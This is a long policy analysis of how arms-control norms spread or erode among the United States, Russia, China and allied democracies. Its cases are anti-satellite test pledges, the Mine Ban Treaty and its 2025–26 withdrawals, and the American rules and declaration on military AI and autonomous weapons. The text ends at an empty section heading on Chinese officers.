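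Russia and China have conducted no destructive satellite tests since Harris announced the American pledge in April 2022, but this is weak evidence that they copied it, because such tests were always rare. China destroyed a satellite in 2007 but no others in the fifteen years before the announcement. Between them, Russia and China conducted two destructive missile tests from 2007 to early 2022. At that rate, the chance of seeing none between April 2022 and December 2026 would be slightly better than even without any pledge.

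Russia and China also have their own reasons to stop destructive tests, since both depend on satellites that debris could hit. Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju argue in *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that the tests have limited military use. A missile that can intercept another missile needs nearly the same parts as one that can hit a satellite, and the satellite is often the easier target because it follows a predictable path. A country can therefore learn most of what it needs from missile defence tests. Sooi's Chinese expert said that a country which has already shown it can hit a satellite has no technical reason to prove it again, and that international pressure and legal liability discouraged it from testing again even without the American initiative.

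The lack of debris in October 2026 doesn't show much either. In 2020, two years before the pledge, the United States had already accused Russia of firing a projectile in orbit without hitting anything. Evidence that a Russian or Chinese general wanted a destructive test and was refused because of the norm would show much more, but none has become public.

### What each method achieved

Washington used pressure to get a promise from China, the country whose conduct it wanted to change, and this probably helped to reduce the thefts for about two years. The pressure worked because investigators could name individual officers and because Xi wanted a successful visit. Washington also had to keep it up constantly. Once Beijing expected bad relations whatever it did, the threat of worse ones was bound to have less effect.

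The coalition has lasted longer but has not visibly changed any country's behaviour. It mainly makes the next destructive test more embarrassing. A Canadian representative told Sooi that the pledges make it easier to call out bad behaviour. Embarrassment may not deter Russia, which carried out a destructive test in 2021 despite the danger to its own cosmonauts and has had less of a reputation to protect since it invaded Ukraine. The United States used the same method for its 2023 declaration on military AI, with a similar result.

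The United States, which founded the coalition, may also be losing interest. In July 2026 it gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space but left out its own pledge, according to the Lowy Institute article. Congress has never made the pledge law, so any president can drop it.

In 1985 Congress barred American tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow also refrained. A year later Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. The 2022 pledge did not require reciprocity, so Moscow and Beijing could vote against it, keep the option to test and still benefit from American restraint.

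## Landmines: what happens when the rival does not follow

Most members of the pledge against satellite tests gave up nothing, because they had no anti-satellite missiles. The treaty against anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them, required countries to give up weapons their armies might have been relying on, even if the army across the border kept its own. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Several of Russia's neighbours joined anyway, and five of them have now left.

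### A ban made without the great powers

In the mid-1990s, governments discussed landmines under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, where decisions required every state's agreement. The states that used mines most would accept only modest limits. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Small and middle powers then worked with campaign groups and deliberately bypassed the UN talks, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which came into force in March 1999.

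Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land. They can't exempt themselves from any part of the treaty, and they can't withdraw while at war. Mines designed for vehicles remain legal.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have to do without mines even if an invader uses them, because a mine can kill a farmer years later whichever army laid it.

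Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Bill Clinton was an early champion of a landmine ban, but the United States stayed out of the treaty because it wanted mines to defend South Korea.

### Did it change the states that stayed out?

Many theories of international politics hold that rules need powerful states to create and enforce them, so a treaty that those states reject should achieve little. *Norms without the great powers* (Bower, 2015) uses the mine ban to question this. According to E-International Relations' review, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower's later book argues that some non-members have partly adopted the norm and support a complete ban at some point in the future. On this view, the great powers have to engage with a norm they officially reject. But Bower also warns that some non-members look for other legal arrangements that would narrow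 the ban.

The production figures support this only weakly. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines and as many as 40 have stopped, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the yearly report of the campaigners who pressed for the treaty. But 36 of those 40 were treaty members, which had to stop. Only Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped without being members. Another twelve states, including Russia and China, have never ruled out making more, though the campaigners think only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are actively making or developing them.

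Stated policy moved further. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the treaty, and votes in favour rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024. India, Pakistan and Cuba abstain but say that they share the treaty's humanitarian aims and have special security needs. Finnemore and Sikkink would count such explanations as a sign that a norm exists. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2024. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2024* (2024) records that nobody voted against it for a quarter of a century, until Russia did in 2023.

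The best evidence for Bower comes from the United States. Until 2024 it transferred no anti-personnel mines, made no new ones, used them in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002 and paid for more mine clearance than any other country, according to Abramson. In 2014 Barack Obama barred their use outside Korea. The Pentagon also promised not to "assist, encourage or induce" others outside Korea to do anything the treaty forbids, according to DVIDS's *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2014). That wording comes from the treaty, so the United States was copying into its own rules a norm from a treaty it had refused to sign.

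Some of this restraint had other causes, though. Washington stopped exporting the mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed. In the following decades it mostly fought weaker armies far from home and had little use for minefields, so it was never under much pressure to abandon its restraint.

### Russia's mines in Ukraine

Russian forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, in what ICBL-CMC calls the most widespread use in decades. One of them, the POM-3, reacts to vibrations in the ground. Russia had been developing it since at least 2015, so it was designing new mines while the United States was restricting its own.

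Russia and the United States both belong to a weaker agreement, the Amended Mines Protocol of 1996, which permits anti-personnel mines but regulates them. Armies must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and any anti-personnel mines they scatter from a distance must destroy or deactivate themselves. Russia's record on this safety norm is poor. Verified footage from Russian military channels shows drones dropping small mines in residential areas of Kherson, where they injured several people. Russian units have also posted videos of drones laying the PMN-4, a pressure mine for which ICBL-CMC lists no self-destruct mechanism.

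### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced the same plan two weeks later, but said the country faced no immediate military threat.

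All five gave formal notice that summer, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. The three Baltic states left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

No country had left the treaty before these five. All of them had attended its meetings, voted for the yearly resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to make mines themselves. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wants to be able to mine the country's borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

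Their armed forces had not been asking to withdraw. The Latvian military advised against it in January 2024. In December 2024, three months before the joint statement, the commander of Estonia's forces, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to leave. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not consider the mines a critical capability. Finland reviewed the question again in early 2025 but never published the result, so its reasons for changing course are partly unknown.

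One explanation is that members can't leave the treaty during a war, so a government that thinks it might want mines in the next one has to leave while it is at peace. This rule was meant to hold members to the ban when they were most tempted to break it, but it also gives members that fear a war a reason to leave early.

### Ukraine suspends the treaty

Ukraine could not withdraw because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. It argued that it had joined relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that the invasion had fundamentally changed its circumstances. Global Rift reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry also says Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

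The other members rejected Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty in December 2025, stating that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They are surely right about the law. The treaty applies in every war, whoever started it, and Ukraine knew that when it joined. But their position requires Ukraine to fight Russia's invasion without a weapon that Russia is using against it.

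Ukraine began to depart from the treaty well before it said so. It still held nearly 3.4 million anti-personnel mines fifteen years after its deadline for destroying them. In 2022 its rockets apparently scattered mines around Russian-occupied Izium, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. By 2025 Ukrainian workshops were 3D-printing mines for drones to drop. According to ICBL-CMC, the deputy director of a Ukrainian demining centre told Le Monde that "moral considerations have no place when defending oneself".

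### American policy moves back and forth

Donald Trump cancelled Obama's limits in 2020 because, the White House said, they could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage during a conflict against our adversaries". Joe Biden restored them in June 2022, then made an exception in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, replaced Biden's rules with an interim policy. The memorandum (Department of War, 2025) calls landmines a "force multiplier" against enemies who may have greater numbers. It removes the geographic limits and lets regional commanders approve mines in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances". In March 2026 American forces reportedly dropped anti-vehicle mines near villages in Iran. The system that scatters them can also carry anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary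 Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked whether it had done so, but nobody has established that it did.

American presidents made all these changes by order, which is also how the United States makes its rules on autonomous weapons. But even the looser policies, which dropped the near-ban, kept one safety norm. Both of Trump's policies permit only mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, and Hegseth's memorandum requires new mines to do so within 30 days, with a backup in case the mechanism fails. That is stricter than the protocol requires. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, considers the idea of a safe mine a fallacy, but the rule has lasted, probably because American commanders rarely want a minefield to stay active after the battle.

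### Did the democracies copy Russia?

By 2026 several democracies had moved towards Russia's position on mines, without any movement by Russia towards theirs. This looks like diffusion in reverse, in which states drop a norm because a rival ignores it. Competition fits this case better than the other ways practices spread.

Ukraine is the clearest case, because it complained about the advantage Russia got from mines. The other five are harder to interpret. Russia had always been outside the treaty, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012 knowing that. Their governments cited the danger of a Russian attack, not Russia's use of mines, as their reason for leaving, and they might have left even if Russia had laid no mines in Ukraine. They seem to have changed their minds about how likely a war was.

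Going without landmines next to an army that had them was tolerable while war seemed remote, but the prospect of invasion makes it much worse to be the only side that keeps a norm. So a democracy that hopes its example will eventually persuade a rival also has to hope that the rival does not frighten it, or its allies, into abandoning the norm before that happens.

Other members did little to punish withdrawal. The final report of their December 2025 meeting expressed "regret". According to Abramson, New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Governments that sympathised with the five countries' fear of Russia could not easily shame them for leaving.

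### The case that the norm still holds

The treaty's defenders point out that nearly all its members stayed. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, bringing the membership to 162, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). That is two fewer than in 2024 and about four fifths of the world's states.

The withdrawals were concentrated among Russia's neighbours. Five of the six European NATO members that share a land border with Russia have left the mine ban treaty, and only Norway, which has a short border in the Arctic, remains. A neighbour of Russia can therefore keep the norm, but most of the other members that stayed have much less reason to expect a Russian invasion.

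The defenders also think governments overrate mines, and some of their best evidence comes from the countries that left. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said mines were only a small addition to other barriers, did little against mechanised infantry and would need watching around the clock in peacetime. He preferred more modern weapons.

The war in Ukraine has weakened parts of this argument. In April 2025 a Ukrainian unit apparently used drones to drop anti-personnel mines on Russian soldiers trying to slip into its positions, which is a different task from stopping armoured vehicles. And a country that can lay its mines within 48 hours, as Tusk intends, does not have to guard minefields in peacetime.

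The harm to civilians is less disputable. MAG reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, a tenth more than the year before, and that about 84 per cent of them were civilians. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the campaigners' yearly report, said the five states had renounced their obligations "in a matter of months", but that clearing any mines they lay could take decades (Landmine Monitor (2025)).

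If Kalniņš was right, the five governments gave up the norm for a weapon they hardly need. A rival's refusal can then lead a democracy to abandon its restraint even when the rival gains little by refusing, as long as the democracy's leaders believe the rival gains a lot. Similarly, a government that thinks Russia or China is moving faster without a testing rule for military AI might drop its own, even if the untested systems work badly.

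## American rules for autonomous weapons and the attempt to spread them

The United States has had a testing rule for autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no other country had published such a detailed policy. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and three weeks later the State Department invited other governments to accept similar principles. Nearly 60 countries had done so by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, complaining that America's competitors were using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

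### What the directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire, so its commander exercises judgment mainly by deciding when to switch it on. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy, although journalists have reported that official policy requires one.

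Before the military fields a weapon, engineers must check its hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and turn its functions on and off. If the software changes later, testers must check that the change has not weakened the safety features.

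Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows for human judgment and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that there is a plan for testing. Before the weapon enters service, the vice chairman and two under secretaries review the test results, the training and the legal review. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

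Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt from these reviews, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. It also leaves out systems that are not weapons, a category that seems to include a program that only suggests targets to a human planner. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

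The revised directive also applies five ethical principles that the secretary of defence adopted for all military AI in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** people exercise judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design.
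- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, found the 2023 version weaker in places than the 2012 original. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon was robust enough to minimise failures, but now it has to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The Pentagon also deleted several references to "control". An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Those questions are fair, but the Pentagon did not define judgment either.

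Outsiders can't tell how much the reviews matter. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A Chinese officer who reads the American rule therefore can't learn whether it has ever stopped or delayed a weapon. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to lead by example, because a rival is most likely to take a rule seriously after seeing the country that made it give something up to follow it.

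### The declaration, clause by clause

The first version of the State Department's declaration listed twelve practices, including one on human control over nuclear weapons. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten and leaves out the nuclear one. Nearly all of the ten have a close counterpart in the Pentagon's rules.

| Clause | What states should do | Closest American rule |
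|---|---|---|
| A | Make sure their armed forces adopt the principles | The directive applies throughout the Pentagon |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to follow international law, and consider using AI to protect civilians | Legal reviews before development and fielding |
| C | Have senior officials oversee systems whose use could have grave consequences | The two senior reviews |
| D | Minimise unintended bias | "Equitable" |
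| E | Make sure personnel exercise appropriate care | "Responsible" |
| F | Let their own defence staff audit methods, data and design | "Traceable" |
| G | Train users to understand a system's limits and not trust it too readily | Operator training |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | "Reliable" |
| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life | "Reliable" and the directive's testing rules |
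| J | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching a system off | "Governable" |

The declaration is broader than the directive. Shawn Steene, who helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon, wrote with Jenks in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that it covers all military AI, including payroll software and programs that help commanders make decisions. A program that suggests targets therefore falls under the declaration even if the directive doesn't cover it.

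But the declaration is less demanding than the directive. It says "senior officials" must oversee dangerous systems, but doesn't specify which officials or require them to approve a weapon twice. It omits the directive's best-known phrase, on human judgment over the use of force. Clause G calls only for trained people to make informed judgments about using a system. Steene and Jenks explain that clause F gives nobody outside a country's defence establishment a right to inspect anything. Governments that endorse the declaration promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate.

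China could have endorsed this text without revealing much or giving up any weapons. That should have made endorsing it easier, but it also means that an endorsement would have shown little about China's weapons.

An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons, called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. Steene and Jenks describe the declaration as only a first step, after which governments would share what they had learned.

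Some copying had already happened among allies. In 2021 NATO adopted principles for military AI that closely resemble the American ones of 2020. The Pentagon had promised "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and NATO promised "proactive steps" to do the same. But America's allies had trusted channels for learning from the Pentagon and a strong interest in working with its forces, both of which Russia and China lack.

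### Who signed what

No country had publicly endorsed the declaration by August 2023, six months after its launch, but support then grew quickly. In March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries attended the first meeting of endorsing states and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That October, the deputy secretary of defence, Kathleen Hicks, said close to 60 countries had endorsed it, DefenseScoop (2024) reported.

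Governments were also signing texts at a separate series of summits on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first, in The Hague. The Washington declaration and the summit's own "call to action" came out there on the same day, so they are easy to confuse. China joined the call to action but has never joined the declaration. Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* mistakenly says China stayed out at The Hague as well as at the next summit, in Seoul. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, correctly reported that China had not joined the declaration.

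| Date | Text | States that joined | United States | China | Russia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | 57 | Yes | Yes | Not invited | *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* |
| 1 November 2023 | American declaration | 32 | Yes | No | No | Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | American declaration | 45 | Yes | No | No | Wang |
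| January 2024 | American declaration | 51 | Yes | No | No | Breaking Defense |
| March 2024 | American declaration | 54 | Yes | No | No | Akin Gump |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, Seoul | About 60 | Yes | No | No | Free Press Journal |
| October 2024 | American declaration | Close to 60 | Yes | No | No | DefenseScoop |
| February 2026 | Principles, A Coruña | 35 of 85 attending | No | No | No | Reuters, in Dawn |

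The declaration gained 22 endorsers between the start of November 2023 and March 2024, but only about half a dozen in the next seven months. By then, almost a third of the UN's members had endorsed it, roughly the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading by itself. But growth had slowed, probably because most governments inclined to follow Washington had already signed.

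Russia's absence from The Hague is weak evidence of its views, because the organisers did not invite it after its invasion of Ukraine. China's choices are better evidence. The call to action committed China to little more than further talks and using military AI in line with its legal obligations. At the summit, China recommended working through the United Nations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. When the declaration gained its 45 endorsers that November, analysts told Wang that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options.

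American sponsorship may also have put China off, as it apparently did with the pledge against anti-satellite missile tests. But it can't be the whole explanation, because China also stayed out of the Seoul blueprint, which South Korea sponsored.

Far fewer countries signed the A Coruña text than the earlier two. It was still non-binding, but its principles were more concrete, which made some governments uncomfortable, according to Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process. This fits Depp's view that broad wording makes agreement easier. But the United States also stayed out for the first time, which may have made it easier for others to do the same. One summit is too little evidence to separate the two effects. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and South Korea signed anyway, so the main American allies kept to the norm after Washington had stopped promoting it.

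### The talks in Geneva

Most governments want something stronger than a declaration. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which regulates or bans weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Landmine campaigners abandoned this forum in the 1990s because its decisions require every member's agreement.

The United States has long opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. It argues that the laws of war already apply and that governments should agree on how to follow them. But it used to propose texts of its own. In 2021 it suggested a voluntary code of conduct. In May 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles on which autonomous weapons existing law prohibits and how armies should protect civilians from the rest. In December 2023 it voted for a UN General Assembly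 resolution that asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on the subject. Russia voted against that resolution, and China abstained.

By 2026 the United States was trying to cut parts of a draft text that most of the other countries supported. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions at a meeting in early September. One diplomat warned that the talks might drop key provisions that governments had discussed for years. Another said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, and Russia, India and Turkey supported it. The United States also formally asked at least six governments for their backing, which one diplomat took as a sign that it still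 wanted an agreement.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because military powers including the United States and Russia opposed it, JURIST reported. Instead, a group of experts will draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Only then will governments decide whether it should be legally binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations at once. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a clearer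 task but any state that opposes a binding text can still block it at the end.

China's position is less clear. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But Chinese papers for the talks have defined such weapons very narrowly. One defining feature is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few commanders would want a weapon like that, so China could support the ban and give up almost nothing, much as it could with its draft treaty on weapons in space. Reports of the November conference name the United States and Russia as opponents of a treaty mandate but do not name China. Decisions require consensus, so there was no vote to show where China stood.

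The United States and Russia ended up on the same side without either needing to copy the other. Both already opposed a treaty in 2019, and both say existing law is enough. The bigger change was that the United States went from asking other governments to accept more rules in 2023, even if weak ones, to asking them to accept fewer in 2026.

### Trump's order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that.

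The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives three main reasons for changing course: earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers and made it hard for them to get the best technology. It adds that competitors had meanwhile kept deploying autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Trump responded by moving to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment.

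In 2023, American officials complained that Russia and China did not explain how they kept military AI safe, and offered the American rules as a model. In 2026, the administration cited its competitors' lack of care as a reason to move faster, which is close to the opposite of the hope behind the declaration.

The memorandum still requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing. It also orders the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to write standard methods for testing AI and to plan a test range. If the Pentagon followed all of this, it could revise the directive without weakening it much. The outcome depends largely on which existing safeguards officials decide are unnecessary barriers.

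The update was due on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so foreign governments may never see some of the new rules.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to object to the speed of the revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead American weapons to hit American troops, allied forces or civilians in the countries that host them. A host government might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. He added that an enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. If Gallego is right, the United States needs the safeguards to keep its own allies, whether or not Russia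 or China copies them.

A Pentagon official responded to critics in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The first claim overstates what the directive requires, since it permits weapons that attack "without further intervention by an operator" once a person has activated them. If officials describe the rule as stricter than it is, foreign governments have even less reason to rely on American descriptions of it.

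Others were less worried than Gallego. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons whatever the new text said. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said any policy would be out of date within six months and had to account for what adversaries were doing. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

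Horowitz's confidence makes most sense for failures that soldiers notice, such as a drone that crashes or attacks its own side. An army has less immediate reason to notice when its software selects civilian buildings as targets. During the war with Iran in 2026, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. AI systems helped identify targets in that war, but it is unclear whether they contributed to this mistake.

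### Can a supplier set stricter limits than the Pentagon?

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from private companies, some of which restrict how customers may use it. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented. Anthropic was trying to hold the American military to a stricter limit on autonomous weapons than the military's own directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review.

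Trump's memorandum took the Pentagon's side. It requires the government to make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that troops rely on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though the memorandum's wording is less direct. The strongest argument for the policy concerns companies that can switch off a system in the middle of a battle, not those that write limits into a contract before a sale.

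The administration also argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should answer for military decisions, because no voter chose the managers of an AI company. But if law and Pentagon policy are the only limits, the content of the policy matters more. Hegseth removed the suppliers' limits from future contracts a few months before Trump told him to update the Pentagon's own limits.

### Congress's draft rules and a new command

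In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write much of the existing directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence policy bill would keep the senior reviews and set criteria for testing. It would also define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses.

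A law would be harder to reverse than a directive and would give foreign governments more reason to believe that American restraint would last. But the House committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to consider these issues when it updates the directive, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

The Senate committee supported the military use of autonomous weapons. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its testing rules would rely heavily on the office that oversees operational tests, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds. Without enough testers, the armed forces would have to delay weapons or test them less thoroughly, whatever the law required.

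Hegseth announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the command is meant to overcome a purchasing system that can't keep up with the technology. A planning team called Project Agincourt is to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer.

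Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo describes the command's mission as building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than what they destroy. The mission statement does not mention testing or human judgment, but that alone doesn't show the command will neglect them, since the directive applies to every part of the Pentagon.

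The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, when the experts in Geneva will still be drafting their instrument.

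## What China and Russia say and do about military AI

China and Russia have both described what states in general should do about military AI, but neither appears to have published the orders its own officers follow when they build, test and supervise an autonomous weapon. When Washington launched its declaration in 2023, Russia had been submitting papers to the Geneva talks for years, and China had published a position paper on military AI fourteen months earlier. An American official still complained at the time, with some justification, that neither country had explained how it kept its military AI safe.

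### What China would ban

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks countries to keep weapons under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also calls for trained operators and regulation that varies with the risk, and asks states to avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could cause serious harm. Most of this would fit in the American declaration. Other passages, clearly aimed at Washington, tell major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" and object to governments stretching the idea of national security.

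In a working paper for the Geneva talks seven months later, China (2022) proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which each country would regulate for itself. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
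3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested a ban only on weapons that have all five characteristics. Suppose a crew sends a drone over a valley for half an hour to attack any tank it finds. The drone can kill and operates without further help, but the ban would not cover it if the crew could call it back. If the enemy jams the radio link, the crew can no longer stop the drone, but the ban still would not apply because the drone attacks only tanks and does not learn. The drone would not be "acceptable" either, because China requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Many of the weapons that worry other governments would likewise be neither banned nor acceptable. The fourth characteristic adds little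 to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

As written, the requirement that people can always suspend a weapon is stricter than the American directive, which allows a weapon to finish its attack on its own within a set time and area. But China let each country decide how to carry out the requirement and proposed no inspections.

*Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) attributes China's support for a ban mainly to geopolitics. Chinese analysts who had watched the Gulf War and American drone strikes saw the United States as the leader in autonomous weapons, and a ban could hold the United States back. Some of the researchers attended the Geneva talks and saw no sign that the Chinese delegation was in a hurry for a treaty.

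More recently China has promoted "human-centered" or "people-centered" military AI. Li Chijiang, an arms control official at the foreign ministry, explained the idea at the February 2026 summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The ministry had described it more fully in a submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), where it said that humans must always bear final responsibility, weapons must stay under human control, and military AI must respect human dignity and rights. Like the American directive, the submission doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

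The 2025 submission also leaves out the demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. China may not have dropped the demand, since the submission praises the 2021 paper that contains it, but a critic who wants to hold Beijing to it now has to quote the 2021 paper.

### What Chinese officers read about AI and command

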